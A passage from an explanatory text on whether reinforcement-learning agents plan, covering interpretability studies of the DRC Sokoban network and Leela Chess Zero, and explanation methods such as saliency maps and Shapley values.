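Finally, the comparison must have a causal effect on the action. A network might represent both outcomes but choose by some other route, so that looking ahead makes no difference to what it does. To test this, the engineer can overwrite the part of the activations that represents the end of the left corridor, so that it indicates a locked door. The robot should then go right. If she makes both corridors appear locked, it should do something else, such as wait or turn back. Checking several such changes guards against the climber's problem, because an intervention that merely disrupts the network may also change the robot's direction,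 but it would not keep changing it to the one that the altered outcomes favour. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks that nobody gave a planning procedure ever meet all of these conditions.

The same conditions apply to an agent that thinks in text. The office agent's chain of thought represents two outcomes, a room with too few seats and a room with enough, and compares them in English, so the agent appears to have deliberated. An experimenter could change "room A holds six" to "room A holds sixteen" and "room B holds ten" to "room B holds four", then let the agent continue. If it still books room B, the written comparison did not decide the booking.

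## Do policies trained without a planner plan before they act?

A delivery robot that goes left because left has a value of 7 and the alternative has a value of 6 does not look ahead when it chooses. Other model-free agents may plan, because a network can learn a planning procedure that nobody programmed. The most detailed search for such a procedure has been in a small network that plays a box-pushing puzzle.

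### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and floor. In the levels researchers use, the player must push four boxes onto four targets. Stepping into a box pushes it one square, and the player can never pull. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and one careless push can make the level impossible to finish.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced DRC, or Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, an agent design that plays this game very well. A ConvLSTM is a network layer with a memory laid out like a map. Each square of the board has its own set of numbers, and the layer updates them using the numbers at neighbouring squares. The most studied version stacks three such layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The memory carries over between moves, so what the network computes at the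 start of a level can still affect a push many moves later.

The agent learned from reward alone. It received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target, −1 for moving one off, and a small penalty for every step. It outputs a probability for each move and a single estimate of the return from the current position, but no Q-value for each move.

### Signs of planning in behaviour

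Many definitions of planning require an agent to run a model of the world forwards and inspect the results. Guez and colleagues asked how to classify a network that had learned to imitate this procedure almost perfectly. They judged planning by what an agent can do, and argued that a planner should cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from fairly few examples, and do better when it has more time to think.

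The DRC agent did all of this. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while a rival network designed around forward simulation solved 84 per cent. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. When the researchers trained it on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had practised, compared with 33.5 points worse for a smaller version of the network. To test whether extra time helped, they held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels. Its success rate rose by about 5 per cent, although it saw nothing new while it waited.

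These results made planning a reasonable guess in 2019, but they did not rule out a large collection of learned rules of thumb, some of which might take several ticks to compute. Distinguishing between the two explanations required looking inside the network.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They test for this with a three-step procedure:

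1. Train probes to find information that a planner in this environment could use.
2. Watch how that information changes before the agent moves.
3. Alter the information and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

For Sokoban, the researchers guessed at two concepts for each square: the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Because these labels depend on what the agent does later, the researchers let it play 3,000 levels, labelled every position afterwards, and trained probes to predict the labels from the agent's activations at the time.

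Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, and it had only 160 adjustable weights, 32 for each of the five values. It still did far better than a similar probe that received the contents of the board instead. Giving it the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares as well helped very little. The network therefore seems to store its forecast for a square at the matching place in its memory, so one can draw the forecasts on the board as arrows. The arrows usually join up into routes from particular boxes to particular targets. Some arrows are wrong, more often on the agent's own path than on the boxes' routes.

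The drawings also show how a plan forms. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, and over the resulting 15 ticks the arrows predicted its later actions more and more accurately. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. In one level, the early arrows routed a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, a longer, workable route had replaced them. In other levels, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target, and then one of the routes switched to a free target.

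The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the drawings can't show how often such corrections happen. In one experiment, a box and its target lay at the far end of a corridor, and a second box stood beside a target in the entrance, so the obvious first push would shut the agent out. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. It needed to wait two steps to do as well when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three steps when it was 14. One would expect this if the plan has to extend back from the far end before it can affect the push at the entrance.

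### Rewriting the plan

The arrows could still be a by-product with no effect on the agent's moves. To find out, the researchers used the probes to write into the network's memory. A trained probe has a list of 32 weights for each value, and adding that list to the activations at a square pushes them towards that value:

new activations = old activations + weights for "never" (or for "up", "down", "left" or "right")

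The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, it took the short path. The researchers wrote "never" on the squares of the short path at every step, and wrote the appropriate direction on the first square of the long path until the agent had stepped there. A trial succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long path. In another 200 levels, the short and long routes were for a box instead of the agent. For comparison, the researchers repeated both experiments with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

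| Layer edited | Agent takes long path, trained probe | Agent takes long path, untrained probe | Box takes long route, trained probe | Box takes long route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly did better than meaningless edits, but the meaningless edits still redirected the agent in about three trials out of ten in most conditions, so some of the successes may be due to disruption. Much of the success also depended on the "never" edits that closed the short path. Without them, the success rates fell, especially for the agent's own path.

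The most persuasive result comes from levels where an edit made the agent play better. The researchers returned to the corridor with a box at its entrance and made 200 such levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. In one version of the experiment, they wrote into the agent's plan only that it would step through the entrance. When they did this in the second layer, the agent often solved the level, which required pushing the box out of the way, a step nobody had written into its plan. A crude edit might disrupt an agent's behavior, much as the climber's thought loosened his grip, but it would be surprising if disruption alone often helped the agent solve puzzles that it otherwise always fails.

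Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues set a harder test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They trained their own DRC network and intervened at 24,000 points in difficult standard levels, which were not designed to offer two convenient routes. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing what the probe read changed the direction of the box in 49.3 per cent of cases. The edits tended to fail when the new push would have trapped the box. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap, which raised the figure to 82.5 per cent. In most cases, when they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it formed a better one and followed it.

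The probe for the agent's own steps had much less effect, at 7.1 per cent on the strict measure and 20.7 per cent on the lenient one. This seems to contradict the table above, but the interventions differed. Bush and colleagues kept erasing a whole path while another was open. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so the memory of the surrounding squares still held the old plan. The agent's steps also depend heavily on where the boxes have to go, so the plan for the boxes probably matters most in this network.

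### Pacing for time

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. In their version of the game, the agent loses 0.1 points with every step, so one would expect training to remove this habit unless it brought some benefit. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so a two-step detour makes up for the 0.2 points it loses if it raises the chance of finishing by only about two percentage points.

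The researchers suspected that pacing gives the network extra ticks to improve its plan. They found 13,702 cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps, when a wrong push can do the most harm. They compared steps inside cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes. They scored the decoded plans with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a probe misses moves or predicts moves that never happen. Plans scored 51 at the start of a cycle and 68 at the matching steps elsewhere. The plans then improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points otherwise. The comparison would be weak evidence by itself, because a worse plan has more room for improvement.

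Experiments that changed how much time the agent had are more convincing. Holding it still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels it then followed its original course for 30 moves or more. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still that carried a smaller penalty than walking. These agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent pacing or standing stayed roughly the same.

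The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved only when it waited six steps first, it would have pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without the wait.

Taufeeque and colleagues call most of this pacing deliberate. They have a good case if they mean that it is no accident. It is less clear that the agent paces because it has detected that its plan is unfinished. A weak plan might fail to trigger a push, and the agent may have learned in training to walk in a circle meanwhile because doing so is harmless. Pacing also doesn't always provide useful thinking time. After the agent has made a level unsolvable, it walks in cycles until the time limit.

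### How the network builds a route

Probes show that a plan is present but not how the network produces it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure by examining the weights of the 2024 network. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers per square. The map of one of these numbers across the whole board is called a channel, so the network has 96 channels. The team found that 59 of them hold parts of the plan, and named these path channels. In a "push right" channel, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the plan can have two boxes cross the same square at different times and in different directions.

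When the researchers wiped the state that the path channels carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the channels directly also gave better control than the earlier probes. On the lenient measure, it redirected boxes in 86.3 per cent of cases and the agent in 53.2 per cent, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 per cent for the probes. The researchers think the probes partly relied on channels that only accompany the plan.

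Routes grow through what the paper calls plan-extension kernels. A kernel is a small table of weights that determines how the value at one square affects the squares around it. Suppose a box stands on the second square of a row and its target is the seventh. In simplified form, the "push right" channel then develops as follows:

1. The network detects the box and the target, and activates squares 2 and 6.
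2. A forward kernel extends the route from square 2 to square 3. A backward kernel extends it from square 6 to square 5.
3. Both ends reach square 4, and the route is complete.

Other kernels let a route turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. Walls produce negative values, which stop routes from passing through. If a route runs into a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative values back along it and erase its last few squares, so that an alternative can grow. The researchers tested this by making the negative values positive. This prevented the erasure in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-range channels, where negative values also have other uses.

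When two routes for a box compete, their directions suppress each other at the squares where they conflict, and soon only the stronger one remains active. In one level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, and both routes stayed active.

The researchers also tested whether the network compares route lengths. They made a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both routes partly drawn. When each route needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter. The agent normally takes short routes because they take less time to draw, and the strength of the path channels does not reflect the step penalty.

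### Does the agent search, and does it deliberate?

Bush and colleagues describe the process as a parallel search from both ends, and the forward and backward kernels support this description. However, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, complete or partial, evaluating the predicted outcome of each, and selecting the plan with the highest value. They saw plans change over time but found no competing plans present at the same time. They also found no probe that could read a value for each plan. The waiting time that a level required did not correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

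Some of this evidence is weak. A* examines positions one at a time, while the DRC network extends many routes together, so different levels might be hard for each even if both search. The network could also represent the value of a plan in a form that the probe could not detect. The 2025 study did find rival routes active at the same time in this network, along with a mechanism that selects one of them. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path channel to a Q-value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But nobody has found the network generating complete plans and ranking them by the return they would bring. The choice between 13 squares and 7 suggests that it does not do this, at least for length.

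If the agent searches, there is a good case that it deliberates. It represents where the boxes would go, abandons some routes because of where they lead, and acts on the route that remains, so it meets the conditions of represented outcomes, comparison and causal effect. If it only repairs a single plan, it may not meet the comparison condition, because it would be considering consequences without weighing one option against another.

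Repairing a plan can also be a way of deliberating. Someone who has to get a sofa into a flat may picture taking it through the front door, realise that the stairs are too narrow, and consider the balcony instead. She has thought about what to do, even without listing and ranking the possible routes. The DRC agent's network can likewise drop a route before the agent has moved a box. This distinguishes it from water in a maze, which nobody thinks deliberates. Water also spreads along every passage and gets through by the shortest one, but it has to actually enter the dead ends. The DRC agent therefore seems to deliberate in a limited way about how to get boxes to targets.

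This makes its actions easier to explain than the robot's left turn. If someone asks why the agent pushed a box away from the corridor, the editing experiment supports the answer "because it was going to go in", even though the agent never said so. Philosophers who think an agent must be able to reflect on its reasons will still deny that this was the agent's reason, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it can reflect on its plans.

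### One small network and one game

The DRC network has 1.29 million weights, far fewer than a language model with billions. It also suits Sokoban unusually well, because its memory has the same layout as the board and each move affects only neighbouring squares. This may have made planning easier to learn, and it certainly makes the plans easier to read. The 2025 team found the same main structures in four more networks, but these had the same design and also played Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different kind of network, and early results from a simple version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. Other researchers have searched for look-ahead in chess networks.

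The results also depend on which concepts the researchers thought of, because a probe detects only what it is trained to detect. Bush and colleagues chose directions of movement because a planner could use them. If the network also plans in terms that nobody has considered, their probes would have missed it. Inspecting the channels one by one reduces this problem, but 21 of the 96 still have no clear interpretation. The researchers cannot yet explain how the agent decides to leave one box and turn to another, or why moving its starting position one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. To do the same for a hospital robot, whose memory may not resemble a map, an engineer would first have to guess what its plans might consist of.

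## When a chess network looks ahead, does that decide its move?

The Sokoban network runs several ticks before each move and can gain more ticks by walking in circles, whereas the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero has to choose its move in a single pass. Researchers have found that it still looks a few moves ahead, but sometimes plays a different move from the one its look-ahead supports.

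### One pass through the network

Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, combines a neural network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. The network has two main outputs. Its policy output gives every legal move a probability, which the search uses to prioritize moves. Its value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

Anyone can switch off the search and play the move the network gives the highest probability. Nothing outside the network then examines future positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network plays well enough on its own to reach a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which few human players achieve.

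Unlike the Sokoban agent, which is model-free, Leela was trained with a planner. The planner searched ahead from each position in the training games, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy to match the share of the search spent on each move. The network therefore learned to imitate the results of looking ahead. It could have done so by looking ahead itself, or by recognising patterns that usually go with good moves, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

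Like the Sokoban network, Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. It updates them in 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares, followed by a feed-forward stage, which works on each square separately.

### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line of play for both sides. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since these probably don't require look-ahead. They also discarded puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, because they would not have known which line to look for inside the network. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

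In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. Counting each side's moves separately, the rook move is the third. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of that third move, so a network that looks ahead should hold information about h4 before it moves the knight.

To look for this information, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example with one piece added or removed. They picked alterations that greatly affected Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from a run on the altered board. They repeated this for every square in every layer and measured how much each replacement reduced the log odds of the correct move.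 The log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability.

In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Replacing those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In later layers, the third move's square mattered less and the first move's square mattered more, as if the information had moved from one to the other.

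One attention head seems to carry much of the look-ahead information. Head 12 in layer 12 has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, that set how much information passes from one square to the other. Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that lets information pass from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50 per cent to 18. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

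Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. The researchers identified 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. They stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from passing information out of the square where it would land. In the example, this should hide the fact that a rook on h4 attacks the king. In 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested, this reduced the log odds by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

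Finally, the researchers trained a probe to identify the third move's destination from the activations, given the square where the first move lands. It did so with 92 per cent accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so the probe was not working out the answer by itself. The 92 per cent applies only to hard puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so it does not measure how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

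### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. These counts include the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. Probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh move their accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network.

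How the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the knight example, and it matters more if the line ends in checkmate. A different head in the same layer is more active in lines without checkmate. Replacing the output of any single head had little effect in three-move puzzles where the opponent doesn't recapture on the first move's square and the third move lands on a different square from the first.

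Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares lines. Cruz therefore collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each line a probability of about one half. When he replaced the activations for the square of the third move in one line, the network often became more likely to begin the other line. The effects were fairly small, but they are what one would expect if the prospects of each line affect the choice between them. Leela therefore arguably meets the comparison condition for deliberation as well as the condition that an agent represent outcomes.

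Cruz says he cannot tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Probes can read the squares of the opponent's replies, but these squares have little direct effect on the network's choice. This is puzzling because a human player who works out a sacrifice has to think about how the opponent will respond. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

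### Forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela fails. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined some of these failures with the logit lens. They ran the network normally up to a chosen layer, set the contributions of all later layers to zero, and read off the resulting move probabilities. This shows which move the network would play if its computation ended there.

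They found many "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move was the network's first choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They kept only puzzles in which the network can finish the winning line once someone has played the correct first move for it, meaning that it gives each of its later correct moves a probability above 50 per cent.

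In 87 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. Most solutions begin with a check or a capture, and almost half end in checkmate. In 68 per cent of the puzzles, the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither gives check nor captures a piece.

In one of these puzzles, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. Every other move loses. The table shows the percentage probability of each of four queen moves at several stages.

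| Black's move | Before layer 0 | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 0.5 | 45.7 | 66.5 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen takes on h2 | 0.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |

The winning capture is already the first choice after layer 0, when the network can hardly have worked out a checkmate. It probably leads because it is a capture that gives check. The capture on h2 also gives check, and it scores well in the early layers too, although it loses the queen. In layer 12, the winning capture rises to 88 per cent and the losing one falls to 3 per cent. That layer contains the head that carries information back from the third move, so look-ahead may explain the change.

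The winning move is still the network's first choice after layer 13, but its probability falls sharply in the last two layers. The network instead plays the queen to c8, a retreat that had a probability of 0.1 per cent two layers earlier. According to the chess engine Stockfish's evaluation, this move leaves Black almost five pawns behind.

The network's own value output also rates the retreat far below the capture on f1. It gives Black a 0.3 per cent chance of winning after queen to c8 and a 99.8 per cent chance after the capture. Across the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's chosen move 97 per cent of the time. However, these ratings require the later positions as input. In the original position, the value output gives Black a 1.4 per cent chance, so it shows little sign of the win even though the winning move leads at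 one stage of the policy's computation. Saying that the network knows it is winning and retreats anyway would therefore be too simple.

### Is look-ahead still running?

A forgotten puzzle need not involve look-ahead. With so many layers to inspect, the correct move might rank first at one of them just because it is a capture, and later layers might drop it for a similarly shallow reason. Sandmann and colleagues therefore used forgotten puzzles to repeat the three experiments that Jenner and colleagues had run.

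The results were similar, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The square of the third move again had an unusually large influence in the middle and late layers. Setting the same single attention weight to zero again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In the queen puzzle, it reduced the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so look-ahead seems to have provided much of the support that move still had. Probes found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

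These experiments show that the network usually looks ahead in forgotten puzzles, but not that looking ahead put the correct move first. Sandmann and colleagues also tested this, using 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead had a detectable effect and the correct move was still first after layer 13. Cutting the one attention weight removed the move from first place in 30 per cent of them. Cutting the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised this to 44 per cent, while similar cuts elsewhere in the two heads removed the move from first place in under 8 per cent. The true share could be higher, since information about the third move can take other routes. In the remaining puzzles, look-ahead may have supported a move that would have come first anyway. The claim that the network "internally solved" the puzzle is therefore much better supported for some forgotten puzzles than for others.

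### The preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues think that learned priors override the solution. A prior here is a general tendency the network acquired because it usually leads to good moves. Giving up a queen is a mistake in most positions, so a network that learns from millions of ordinary positions will tend to avoid it.

To look for such a tendency, they used scores from an old version of Stockfish whose programmers had written separate formulas for features such as the safety of the king and the threats each side is making. For each layer, they calculated how much the layer's preferred moves would change a given score on average:

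average change = sum over all legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the score if it is played)

Suppose a player has two legal moves, an attack that raises the score for the player's own threats by 40 points and a retreat that lowers it by 20. If a layer gives the attack a probability of 0.75, the average change in the score is 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = 25 points. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, the average falls to −5. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats.

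This trend might be unrelated to the forgotten puzzles, so the researchers tried to reverse it. They calculated which change in the activations would make the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction, by half the activations' average size. The network now solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, and pushes in random directions helped far less.

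This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the intervention did more than remove an override, because the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had previously got right. The intervention seems to make the network play more boldly in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices. A further test helps to separate the two effects. When the researchers pushed the network towards attack as early as layer 2, they recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, and about three quarters of the improvement arose in the final layer, so the early push worked mainly by weakening the final layer's effect on the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues say they don't yet know how the network implements the preference.

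They also considered whether the network was only reproducing what it had been trained to imitate. If the search used in training had favoured the quiet moves, the network's final output would have copied that search correctly, mistakes included. They ran the search on the forgotten puzzles, and it spent an average of 93 per cent of its effort on the correct move. The positions had most likely never come up in training, and the network applied a habit that suits more ordinary games.

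The last layer discards the winning sacrifice in these puzzles, but it improves the network's play overall. In a tournament between versions cut off at different layers, the version ending at layer 13 had a rating of 1670 and the full network 2268. With its usual search and enough time, Leela also finds most of the discarded solutions.

The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the causal experiments on only one. Those experiments don't establish how often a robot or a language model discards a solution in this way.

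### A consideration that does not decide the move

Suppose an engineer wants to know why Leela captured on f1 in some other game. She finds that the activations represent the checkmate, that a probe can read it, and that erasing it makes the capture less probable. This evidence shows that the checkmate counted in favour of the move inside the network. It does not show whether the checkmate decided the choice, because she could have found the same evidence in the forgotten puzzle, where Leela did not capture.

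In a forgotten puzzle, the wrong move shows that look-ahead did not decide what the network played. This is harder to detect when the move is correct, because look-ahead and some cruder tendency may both favour it. If the network's computation had ended after layer 0, it would have played the winning capture, almost certainly without any information about the checkmate. Davidson distinguished in the same way between having a reason for an action and acting because of it.

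The engineer has to check whether Leela would have played a different move without the look-ahead. If erasing the checkmate only lowers the capture's probability from 90 per cent to 60, Leela still plays the capture, so something other than the checkmate was enough to put it first. Even if a retreat becomes more likely than the capture, the engineer has learned only about this position, and in the next one the capture might come first with or without the look-ahead.

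It is harder to say what Leela's reason was for moving the queen to c8, if it had one. "To keep the queen safe" fits the general pattern, but the engineer would need to check that weakening the preference for safety changes the move in this position. Even if it does, Leela may not have weighed safety against the sacrifice, as a human player might if she worried that she had miscalculated and decided the risk was too great. It looks more like a player who retreats out of habit without asking whether the habit suits the position, because the retreat loses and the preference seems to reflect what sacrifices usually lead to, regardless of what this one leads to. To settle the matter, researchers would have to find out how the final layer combines the result of look-ahead with the preference for safety.

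## What do explanation methods recover from a policy that says nothing?

The studies of the Sokoban and chess networks each examined the internals of one network, and the researchers started with a good guess about what they would find. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning want methods that an engineer can apply to many policies without such a guess. The main families of method address different questions about the delivery robot's left turn: which parts of the camera image mattered, which rewards the robot expected, what simple rule would have produced the same action, and what would have made the robot go right.

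### Blurring parts of the picture

A saliency map is a copy of the input image that highlights the regions to which a network's output is most sensitive. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari video games. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the current frame and record its logits, the raw scores that it turns into action probabilities.
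2. Blur a small patch of the frame, so that a ball there, for example, becomes harder to locate.
3. Run the network on the blurred frame and record how far the logits move.
4. Repeat this for patches across the whole frame, and colour each patch according to its score.

The score of a patch is

saliency = ½ × sum over all actions of (original logit − logit after blurring)²

An engineer could do the same with the robot's Q-values. Suppose that blurring a person in the right corridor raises Q(right) from 6 to 8 and leaves Q(left) at 7. The person's saliency is ½ × (0² + 2²) = 2. If blurring a sign on the wall lowers Q(right) from 6 to 4, the sign also scores 2. The person counted against going right and the sign counted in favor, but the two are equally bright on the map because squaring removes the direction of the change.

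Greydanus and colleagues tested their method by planting a known cause for some agents' behaviour. They put "hint pixels" encoding a strong player's move at the top of the screen and trained agents to predict that move. They trained other agents with random pixels in the same place. Nobody could tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. They also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Without the maps, 48 per cent of the students thought the agent that read the hints had the more robust strategy. With the maps, this fell to 26 per cent, and the share who chose the other agent rose from 35 to 58 per cent.

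A map is harder to interpret when nobody knows the cause in advance. One agent beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. The researchers at first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the agent prepared its shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent was entirely predictable. That may be right, and changing the opponent's movements slightly would test it. But the agent also had a memory of earlier frames, and the researchers blurred only the current one, so it could have been tracking the ball from memory.

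### Moving the tunnel

Many researchers have used saliency maps to explain their agents' behaviour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on these maps. Forty of the claims went beyond what the agent was focusing on and proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Researchers had backed up only three of the 46 with further experiments. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

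Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations using versions of the games in which they could change the state of play. Moving a wall of bricks, for example, produces a frame that the game could produce on its own. A blurred frame could never occur in a real game, so a network's response to one may reveal little about how it normally works.

The first story came from Breakout, where skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it, so that it bounces behind the bricks and scores quickly. Saliency maps highlight this tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Instead, it became fainter when the researchers moved the wall left and stronger when they moved it right. It also changed when they mirrored the wall or the whole scene.

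The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. These changes made the agent do worse by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The saliency map correctly suggested that the score affected the agent's play, but it didn't show how.

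The third test checked whether enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player, as they had seemed to. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away made almost no difference.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their evidence supports this, though it doesn't show that all three stories were false. In the tunnel and enemy experiments, they measured how the map changed, not where the agent moved its paddle or whether it escaped. An agent could avoid enemies very well even if its saliency map looked the same at every distance from them.

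### Dividing the credit

Blurring one patch at a time can miss features that give the same information. If a crowd and a warning light both indicate that a corridor is blocked, hiding only one may not change the agent's action. Shapley values account for this by considering every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among people who had earned it together.

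Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat the features an agent observes as the partners and the probability of its action as the payoff. One reveals the features one at a time, notes how much each raises or lowers the probability of the action, and averages over every order in which the features could appear:

credit for feature i = average over all orders of [P(action, given i and the features before it) − P(action, given only the features before it)]

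In one example, a car turns right at a junction where a road sign shows the direction of its destination (right) and the distance (10 miles). Car A follows the direction if it can see it and otherwise chooses at random. Car B turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, and otherwise chooses at random. The table gives the probability of a right turn for each car and the resulting credits.

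| | Sees both | Sees direction only | Sees distance only | Sees neither | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For car B, whichever feature comes first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the 0.5 increase, or 0.25.

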